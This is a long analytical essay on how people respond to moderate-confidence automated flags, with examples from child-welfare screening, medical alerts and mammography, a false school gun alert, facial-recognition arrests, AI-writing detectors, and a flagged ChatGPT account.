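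De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise that workers were less likely to follow the label when it was wrong. But workers still followed it in 57% of those cases, a modest nine percentage points less often than when it was right. Before the tool was introduced, workers had screened in 58% of the calls that truly met the criteria for the label. The wrongly labelled calls were less risky according to the model, so without the label we would expect workers to screen in fewer than 58% of them. The label therefore probably accounts for some of the 57%. Every override needed a supervisor's approval, which may have discouraged some overrides and means the corrections may reflect supervisors' judgment as well as workers'.

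In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, so it may still be right about the child. Later investigations provide a partial check on the workers' decisions. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators therefore often agreed with the workers that these families needed help, although they could see much of the same history.

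If the workers formed a view from the call and the records and gave the score only some weight, their decisions would follow the true risk more closely than the score did, even if they never noticed that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But they add that the workers might instead have trusted the displayed data and stopped opening the original records, which would have left them with the same zeros as the model.

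This makes Allegheny close to a best case for human review. The error was in copying data, workers could find the correct data with one search, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they don't know whether people who start the job with the score already in place would check as well as these workers did.

### Whether experts are safer

The contrast between the Allegheny workers and volunteers rating faces suggests that automation bias may be weaker in experts doing their own job. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of those that did used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing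 quickly. Another two gave people with relevant training a task unlike their real work. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias.

Those groups add up to ten studies, not nine, so the count may be wrong. The more serious problem is that the studies differed in much besides who took part. Most of those that found bias involved predictions, such as whether an offender would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche recognise that predictions are harder and tend to increase reliance on AI. About 13 studies are too few to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

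The evidence on false flags partly supports the claim. Very experienced readers ignored the false aneurysm flags, and the NHS readers cleared more healthy mammograms with false prompts than without. Wrong BI-RADS ratings often misled experienced radiologists, though less often than beginners.

Expertise helps a reader judge a spot that someone points out to her, but it can't help with a spot she has passed over. The NHS readers were experts reading the kind of image they read every week, and they still missed about twice as many of the unmarked cancers with the AI as without it.

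Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation is that people without a stake in the result make less effort. The Greek teachers fit this explanation, since they were experts at marking but had little at stake beyond a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. The readers in the mammography experiments also knew that no patient depended on their answers. But Agarwal and colleagues found that paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and those radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task. Money may motivate radiologists less than a real patient would, but the result suggests that effort is only part of the explanation.

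Access to other information explains the pattern at least as well. The Allegheny workers had heard the call and could open the records, while the mammogram readers had only the image that the AI had already analyzed. An expert with nothing else to consult has to rely on her own reading of the image, which the flag can affect. Ziadeh and Knoche note that people rely on AI most when a case is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, as many moderate-confidence cases are.

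Skilled reviewers can lose more from flags than less skilled ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of readers who used an earlier generation of computer prompts. The prompts raised the share of cancers found by the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. The best readers had been finding difficult cancers by themselves, so their detection could fall the most if they began to rely on the prompts.

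## Whether a flag that does not block changes decisions

Hospitals are a good place to study whether a flag changes what people do at work, because they have tried flags of very different strengths on real patients, often in randomised trials. A *hard stop* prevents a doctor from placing an order. A *soft stop* is a pop-up that the doctor can dismiss. A *passive display* only adds a line to the patient's record, which the doctor may not read. Soft stops and passive displays are both non-blocking flags, but only soft stops interrupt the doctor.

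Most of the older alerts use fixed rules rather than AI. The software checks each order against a rule, such as a list of drugs that a patient shouldn't take together, and shows an alert whenever the rule applies. These alerts have no score, so none of them can be classed as moderate-confidence. Trials of them can show the effect of interrupting or blocking a decision, but not how a doctor would treat a score of 40%.

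### An alert that nearly blocked the order

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania designed an alert that blocked orders combining the two drugs unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". In a trial published in 2010, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

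Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the alerts in the first group and 13.5% in the second. The difference is large, but this isn't a pure comparison of a blocking flag with a non-blocking one, because the control group had a pharmacist. The researchers also counted a response as successful only if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. A pharmacist who phoned after 15 minutes could have changed the prescription without the change being counted.

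After six months, the ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the nearly blocked group had received a drug late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that it would be unethical to leave half the clinicians with the old system.

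The trial had 194 nearly blocking alerts. If clinicians had given up only 13.5% of those orders, about 85 more patients would have received the risky combination. Whether preventing that was worth four delays depends on how many of the 85 would have bled. The rule behind the alert was a good one. Strom described the interaction as one of very few "that have been shown to matter". But some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, and they are the ones a block harms.

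In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on hard stops, which are alerts that prevent an action altogether or that only a third party can override. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful testing for possible harm. In one study they reviewed, staff readily accepted the hard stops, probably because they rarely saw one.

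Moderate flags can't be rare in the same way. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, blocking every case with a moderate flag would delay 810 sound cases to stop 90 real problems. An organisation could justify that only if the delay did very little harm or somebody could clear the sound cases quickly.

### What an override rate measures

Doctors override most of the drug alerts that they can dismiss. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. More recently, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports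 an override rate of 98.9% for 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any.

The allergy alerts were graded in a way, because the record showed the patient's past reaction, but this made almost no difference. Doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. This looks like the cry-wolf effect from the laboratory, after much longer exposure to false alarms than the 15 minutes there.

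Many of these overrides were probably correct, though. More than half of the allergy alerts were for opioids, and the most common reactions in the overridden alerts were itching, rash and nausea. Opioids often cause itching and nausea in people who aren't allergic to them, so a doctor treating severe pain will usually be right to prescribe one despite the alert.

An override also doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the alert. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason for an override was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If those doctors did what they promised, the alert changed care in about 60% of the cases counted as overrides. But some may have chosen whichever reason closed the window fastest. To find out, someone would have to check what happened to the patients afterwards.

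Override rates can be much lower when an alert contains information that the doctor didn't already have. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) between 2020 and 2024. They accepted 70% of alerts for patients with the more serious form of the trait and 61% for those with the milder form, so the strength of the warning had some effect.

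The patient's history mattered far more. Prescribers accepted 63% of the alerts overall, but they accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% of the other alerts (912 of 949, by subtraction). The genetic test doesn't measure previous use, so previous use is independent evidence. It doesn't prove that the drug is safe, but it is a sensible reason to give the alert less weight.

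An alert that doctors override nine times in ten may still do some good, because it can prevent errors when they heed it. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* cites research linking drug alerts with a 22% fall in prescription errors.

### The same score as a pop-up and as a note

A trial at three neurology clinics comes closest to isolating how interrupting the doctor changes the effect of a weak AI flag. A model called VSAIL estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt from their record. The flagged patients had the model's highest scores, but few of them are likely to attempt suicide because attempts are so rare. When a patient was flagged, the doctor only had to decide whether to ask them about suicide.

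Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues randomly assigned 596 visits by high-risk patients to one of two displays (*Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support*, 2024). In one, a pop-up interrupted the doctor, and in the other, the same information appeared passively in the patient's chart (VUMC News, *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics*, 2025).

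| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Passive display (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor decided to screen the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Doctor documented a suicide risk assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The second row is the better measure. In the pop-up group, nearly half of the doctors' decisions to screen had no assessment in the record, whereas 11 of the 12 in the passive group had one. Some doctors may have asked the questions without writing anything down, and others may have clicked to get rid of the pop-up. An organisation that counted clicks would have thought the pop-up almost twice as effective as the records suggest.

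The passive display may have had no effect. 2 Minute Medicine's *Interruptive clinical decision supports may be more sensitive for suicide screening* reports that the same clinics did assessments at 8% of visits (64 of 832) in the year before the trial. This isn't a randomised comparison, but it gives no sign that a note in the chart raised the rate. The evidence for passive prescribing alerts is also thin. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found only positive studies of them, but none was randomised.

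We can't tell from the trial whether the extra assessments protected anyone. Walsh and colleagues found no documented suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group, and several hundred visits are far too few to detect a change in something so rare. They did show that doctors will often act on a weak flag if it interrupts them with a request for a quick check. But the trial lasted only six months, and the doctors might have become less responsive if the pop-ups had continued for years.

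### A correct flag with no benefit

Decisions can change without improving the outcome. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms of its own. The rule-based alert appeared when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, had risen by a set amount.

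The hospitals' software randomly assigned each patient to have alerts or not. For patients in the alert group, doctors and other staff who could order treatment saw a pop-up each time they opened the chart. The pop-up linked to a menu of tests, and agreeing or disagreeing with it silenced it for 48 hours. For the other patients, the software recorded "silent" alerts that nobody saw.

| | Usual care | With alerts |
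|---|---|---|
| Order for a drip of intravenous fluid within 24 hours | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Kidney injury noted in the patient's problem list | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.9% | 23.8% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 20.9% | 21.3% |

Staff noticed the alerts and did slightly more, but the patients were no better off. False alarms can't explain this. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients had been misidentified, because of laboratory errors, so the flag's positive predictive value was above 99%. The problem was deciding what to do next, because kidney injury has many causes and few proven treatments, and the alert included no advice specific to the patient, such as which of their drugs might be damaging the kidneys.

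At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those given usual care. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and they warn that the finding needs confirmation. They think chance is an unlikely explanation. The death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, and the effect shrank but remained after they adjusted for differences between the patients.

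The researchers looked for a cause of the deaths and didn't find one. Neither extra fluids nor the number of other alerts accounted for them. The pop-ups may have distracted staff from something more important, or made them feel they had to act when waiting would have been better. The hospitals had waived patients' consent because they assumed an informative alert carried minimal risk.

Later research mostly supports the finding that these alerts change care more than they change outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 2,208 patients that combined an alert with a set of recommended treatments. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but the patients' kidneys did not recover better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled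 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts, although kidney injury worsened in fewer patients.

### Machine-learning alerts for sepsis

Sepsis is a better test of whether a flag can help, because prompt antibiotics save lives. Hospitals increasingly use machine-learning models that score patients' risk of sepsis or of general deterioration, and the models' PPVs are often low. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, in which the model had a PPV of 12% and flagged only a third of sepsis cases. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of deterioration scores in which staff had to examine 4.9 patients to find one who was deteriorating (a PPV of about 20%), or 7.1 with older scoring methods (about 14%). An alert from such a system is a moderate flag by its PPV, even if the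 hospital displays it as a plain alarm.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at a single hospital. An early-warning flag in the record, together with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. This is an unusually good result for an alert, but the message brought in a second person whose job was to speed up treatment, so the flag alone might have had much less effect.

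The other study included 574 patients with sepsis at a Thai hospital. With a machine-learning alert, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, up from 60.1%. The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, because staff were already quick and there was little room for improvement.

Both sets of results cover only patients who had sepsis, so they show what the alert did when it was right and leave out patients who received antibiotics or blood tests because of a false alarm. With a PPV of 12%, there would be about seven false alarms for every correct one. The results also combine alerts of all scores, so they can't show whether the lower-scoring alerts were worth having.

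The most impressive figure comes from a non-randomized study of TREWS, a system that monitored more than 590,000 patients at five American hospitals. Among the sepsis patients TREWS flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they didn't. But clinicians chose which alerts to answer. They may have responded fastest to patients with typical symptoms and missed those with a confusing mixture of illnesses, who would have been more likely to die anyway. Comparing answered with unanswered alerts therefore gives weaker evidence that alerts help than comparing patients with and without alerts.

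*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* compares one hospital before and after it introduced a sepsis model. The share of sepsis patients who went to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%, but the comparison runs from 2011 to 2024, and other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Most research on these models does not examine what happens to patients when a hospital uses the alerts. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did.

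### A second look at scans judged normal

The PRAIM study of German breast screening followed a non-blocking AI flag from the alert to the diagnosis. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues collected data on 461,818 women at 12 sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms separately. If either radiologist found something suspicious, they discussed the case with a senior colleague and decided whether to recall her for more tests.

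Radiologists could choose to read with software from Vara, which employs some of the paper's authors. With the software's "safety net" feature, the radiologist first reads the images without seeing whether the AI finds them suspicious. If she judges them normal but the AI rates them highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region and prompts her to look again. She then accepts or rejects the suggestion. The table tracks the alerts among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

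| Stage | Number of women | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist saw the alert after judging the images normal | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The woman was recalled for tests | 541 | 50% |
| The tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists changed their minds about half the time, although they had just judged the images normal and were free to keep that judgment. Cancer was found in 38% of the recalls that followed, compared with 15.6% of all recalls among women whose radiologists did not use the software.

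The 204 cancers are an upper limit on what the safety net added, because the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

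The study was not randomised, so its results depend a good deal on statistical adjustment. Radiologists decided for each woman whether to use the software, and they used it more for images that the AI classified as normal. The recall rate was higher with the software before adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) but slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3). Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a sham comparison in which the software could have had no effect, and they found almost none. That is reassuring, but a randomised trial would be better evidence.

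The safety net covers only images that the AI rates as highly suspicious, so its success doesn't show that moderate flags are useful. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* warns that the benefits of AI in screening often come mainly from high-confidence cases and may shrink near the threshold for a decision. Earlier software that also marked suspicious areas on mammograms led to more recalls and biopsies without finding more cancers, according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*.

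Only about 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the 10% PPV of the invented moderate band. The AI was confident, but the radiologist had already found nothing wrong, so the chance of cancer was fairly low. Radiologists still took these alerts seriously. Their median reading time was 99 seconds when the safety net was involved and 30 seconds for images that the AI had neither flagged nor tagged as normal. It probably helped that they saw the alert for fewer than one woman in a hundred. A moderate score on images that a radiologist had just judged normal would be right much less often and appear far more often.

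The software also tagged images as "normal" before anyone read them, which may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the group with the software, radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 women with this tag. In the other group, the AI assigned the same tag but nobody saw it, and radiologists found cancer in 25 of 107,164 women. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the first group. We would expect a shortfall like this one of 16 if readers search less without a prompt. But this is weak evidence, because it is a raw comparison of small numbers between groups that differed from the start. Even if the loss is real, it is much smaller than the number of cancers found after radiologists accepted an alert.

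### The net effect

PRAIM shows both a gain and a possible loss from the same tool, which most trials of alerts do not. A fair account of a flag has to include three effects. The *catch rate* below is the share of real problems that the reviewer acts on.

Extra problems caught = flagged cases × PPV × rise in the catch rate

Extra wrongful actions = flagged cases × (1 − PPV) × rise in the rate of wrongful action

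Problems newly missed = real problems among unflagged cases × fall in the catch rate

In the example of 10,000 cases, the moderate band has 90 real problems and 810 false flags, and another 30 real problems have no flag. Like the example, the following rates are invented. Suppose moderate flags raise the catch rate in their band from 40% to 60%, and wrongful actions there rise from 2% to 5%. Suppose also that the lack of a flag reassures reviewers, so their catch rate among unflagged cases drops from 40% to 30%.

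Reviewers then catch 18 more problems in the moderate band (90 × 0.2) and miss 3 more among the unflagged cases (30 × 0.1), for a net gain of 15. They also take about 24 more wrongful actions (810 × 0.03). Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the flag is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful action (24 ÷ 15).

Acting on every moderate flag would make sense only if a miss were more than nine times as bad as a wrong action. These reviewers instead use their other evidence to choose among the flags. They take about 42 extra actions in the moderate band, and 18 of them (43%) are correct, compared with only 10% of the flags. An organisation therefore needs to know how often the extra actions are correct, as well as the PPV.

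The time spent on extra checks can easily cancel the gain. With the losses assumed earlier, 5 units for a miss and 1 for a false action, the flags save about 51 units (75 − 24). Each check adds a loss of 0.3 units, so about 170 extra checks would cancel the saving, far fewer than the 900 flagged cases.

The base rate matters just as much. In the next table, the tool and the invented changes in behaviour stay the same, and only the number of the 10,000 cases that have the problem varies.

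| Base rate | PPV of moderate flags | Extra problems caught | Problems newly missed | Extra wrongful actions | A miss must be worse than a wrongful action by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 90 | 15 | 22 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 3 | 24 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.5 | 0.75 | 25 | 6.6 |

As the base rate falls, the number of problems caught falls in proportion, but the number of wrongful actions barely changes. The same detector, used in the same way, could therefore do much more good at a school where cheating is common than at one where it is rare. In practice, the cry-wolf effect would probably make the catch rate rise less in the last row, where reviewers would see 36 false flags for every real one.

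These figures compare moderate flags with having no tool, but many organisations already show high-confidence flags and are deciding whether to add moderate ones. Without moderate flags, the 90 real problems in that band would look like any other unflagged case, and reviewers might catch only 30% of them. Showing the flags would then raise the catch rate to 60%, or 27 more problems, and reviewers would catch no fewer of the 30 problems that have no flag either way. The case for moderate flags is therefore stronger where reviewers already take the lack of a flag as reassurance.

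An organisation can't work out any of this from its flagged cases alone. It also needs to know what reviewers would have done without the flags, and how many problems they miss when no flag appears. One way to learn the first is to use silent alerts, as the kidney trial did. The software scores every case but hides the flag for a random share of them, and the organisation compares what happens to the two groups. To learn the second, someone has to look closely at a sample of cases that the tool did not flag and the reviewer let pass.

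## What organisations do with a flag after someone has reviewed it

In most of the hospital trials, the clinician who saw the flag also decided what to do about it. In many other organisations, the reviewer passes the case to someone else. That person may receive the flag without the reviewer's verdict, or see an uncertain score presented as a firm accusation, and in either case a careful review protects nobody.

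### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of crisps, and a camera system flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Three safety officials reviewed and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Seventeen minutes after that, police arrived with guns drawn and detained all four boys.

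The system came from Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software scans footage from ordinary security cameras for firearms. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that alerts above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's monitoring staff and then to the school's. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. Principals and some other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

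Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The four students then sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on their claims, some of which appear in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The table shows how the alert passed from one person to the next, and "alleged" marks details that come only from the lawsuit.

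| Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's software, 7:04 p.m. | Camera footage | Raised an alert with 90% confidence (alleged) |
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | The image | Forwarded the alert within seconds |
| Two school safety officials and a police sergeant, 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The alert | Cancelled it |
| The principal, 7:17 p.m. | The alert and its video, but not the cancellation, which she had overlooked | Reported it to the school's police officer, with a screenshot (alleged) |
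| The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local police station, because it was after hours |
| Responding officers, 7:23 p.m. | A report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | Detained four teenagers at gunpoint |

The principal had received the alert as a text message. According to the inspector general, she followed its link to the video, then paused and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the text announcing the cancellation. She told investigators that she noticed the text only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police.

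The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that she had the video and photos and "still overrides the cancellation". This implies that she knew about the cancellation, but the school district and the inspector general both say she did not. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the complaint says that she did not acknowledge the notice, which is consistent with either account.

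The procedure gave her no role in validating alerts, but she could still phone a police officer, as anyone who fears that a pupil has a gun should be able to. Her call bypassed the people who had already resolved the alert.

### How the report became more certain

The responding officers heard about a person "with a weapon", although nobody who had reviewed the alert had concluded that there was one. The principal may have told the school's police officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of an Ars Technica article. If she did, her doubt was not passed on to the responding officers.

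The alert also seemed more credible as it was passed on. The principal's report rested on the same footage that the software had analysed and three officials had already examined, but when relayed by a police officer it would sound like an eyewitness account supported by a professional. A dispatcher who took it as new evidence would be committing dependence neglect, with no way of knowing it.

The image of Allen could have corrected this. The lawsuit alleges that the responding officers had it but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Even a careful look might not have been enough, since an Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). The three officials, however, had recognised the mistake almost at once.

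The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes the finding and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. That question is about the principal's decision, so evidence about how the software detects objects can't settle it.

### A confident alert with a poor record

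If the alert did carry 90% confidence, its score was too high for a moderate-confidence flag. But the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and The Baltimore Banner reports that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Anyone who took the score to mean a 90% chance of a gun would have been badly misled.

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes the other 99% as false positives. That may be a slight overstatement, because a toy gun or a guard's own pistol could trigger a reasonable alert that needs no police response. We also don't know the confidence scores of the other alerts, and alerts scored at 90% may have been right more often than the rest.

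Engel puts the county's false positives at 12 a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so on Engel's figure each camera would produce a false alert about once every two years. Even at that low rate, nearly all the alerts are false, because a visible gun at a school is so rare.

Omnilert defends a low threshold because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That argument is sound as long as a false alert takes only a couple of minutes of an official's time, but the harm is much greater when a false alert can bring armed officers to a group of teenagers. The designated reviewers did their job, but the same notification also went to people who could only worry about it or act on it.

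Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Each extra recipient makes it more likely that someone will miss a cancellation. Suppose that a dozen people besides the reviewers receive every alert, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. With 12 false alerts a day, the county would have a needless police call about every ten weeks. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, but even very careful staff will sometimes fail when so many people receive so many alerts.

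Copying people in can help because a principal may recognise the student, know that the drama club is using a prop, or be close enough to look. The safety staff would want this independent evidence, and they would need to hear it before the police did. That was the purpose of the district's instruction that administrators contact the safety staff directly.

### Keeping the cancellation attached to the alert

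The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, moving everyone from text messages to Omnilert's app, and training school executives and police twice a year. Investigators were told that administrators received training before the system went live, but the district had no attendance records to prove it. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

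Training would help a principal remember whom to call, but it would not stop her from overlooking a text. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. None of the three recommendations clearly fixes that problem.

*Omnilert*, by the students' legal team at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, suggests recording every cancellation automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. By 7:17 p.m., at least eleven minutes had passed since the cancellation, so a dispatcher who checked could have told the officers that three people had already cleared the boy, even though the principal had missed the message.

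Such a rule carries its own risk, because reviewers can cancel an alert by mistake. A new sighting of a gun should also not lose priority because an earlier alert at the same school was false. The dispatcher therefore needs to ask whether the caller has seen something new or is passing on the same picture.

### Face-recognition matches labelled as leads

American police forces commonly tell officers to treat a facial-recognition match as a lead, which may start an investigation but can't by itself justify an arrest. The rule is sensible for a moderate-confidence flag because officers must then look for independent evidence. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how an officer can appear to follow the rule without finding such evidence.

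In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police used facial recognition software to compare a still from the shop's security video with a database of photographs, and the software returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. In their report, they called the match an investigative lead only, not probable cause for an arrest. A Detroit detective then put the licence photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor, who picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

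The contractor had not been in the shop during the theft. She had watched the same security video that the software had searched. The software selected Williams because he resembled the man in that video, so anyone who compared the lineup with the video was likely to choose him too. The detective appeared to have two pieces of evidence, a match and an identification, but both came from the same poor recording.

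Before arresting Williams, police could have gathered better evidence by asking him where he had been that evening, or by looking for records that placed him near the shop or away from it. The warning on the state police report was clear about what a match could not do, but it did not specify what kind of evidence would count as confirmation.

Detroit's settlement with Williams in June 2024 filled that gap. Officers there may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial-recognition match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the matched person to the crime before they can put that person in a lineup.

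A witness who saw the criminal can also fail as a safeguard. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial-recognition match and an identification by the victim. The victim had first-hand knowledge, but the software had supplied a lookalike, which makes an honest mistake more likely than it would be with a suspect found another way. The officers at her door arrested her despite independent evidence against the match, since they could see that she was eight months pregnant and nobody had described the robber as pregnant.

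### Detector scores in university misconduct cases

Universities face the same problem when a lecturer sends a suspicious essay to a misconduct panel. Turnitin, whose detector many of them use, warns that its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Its reports also show an asterisk in place of scores below 20%, with the useful side effect that nobody can quote these weak scores to a panel.

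If a lecturer who became suspicious because of a 45% score tells the panel that the prose also seemed unnatural, the panel may count the same evidence twice. A ban on using the score alone doesn't prevent this, because the lecturer's opinion counts as separate evidence. The rule would have to require evidence that doesn't depend on the score, such as drafts or the student's answers to questions about the argument.

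An early experiment shows the opposite error. In *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Content in Higher Education* (2023), Perkins, Roe and colleagues mixed 22 essays written with ChatGPT into the work that 15 university staff were marking. They had prompted the chatbot to make its text harder to detect. Turnitin's detector found some AI-generated text in 20 of the 22 essays (91%), but staff reported only 12 (54.5%) as possible misconduct. Staff therefore did not report at least eight essays that the detector had correctly flagged.

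These misses were not necessarily bad decisions. On average, the detector classed only about 55% of the text as AI-generated, and the staff couldn't know that every essay was AI-generated. Both the detector and the chatbot have changed a great deal since 2023, so the percentages are no guide to current practice.

A referral can hurt a student even when the panel reaches the right answer. Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025, after some students had waited months for the university to clear them. During such a wait, a student may be unable to get a transcript needed for a job application, even though the flag formally decides nothing.

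### The account OpenAI closed without calling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described violent scenarios to the chatbot. Employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). The company closed the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

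CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports the reasons OpenAI gave a Canadian radio station for not making a referral. The activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company decided that it did not. OpenAI also said it tries not to over-enforce its policies, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and a referral raises privacy concerns. The Baltimore County case makes the concern about distressing police visits hard to dismiss.

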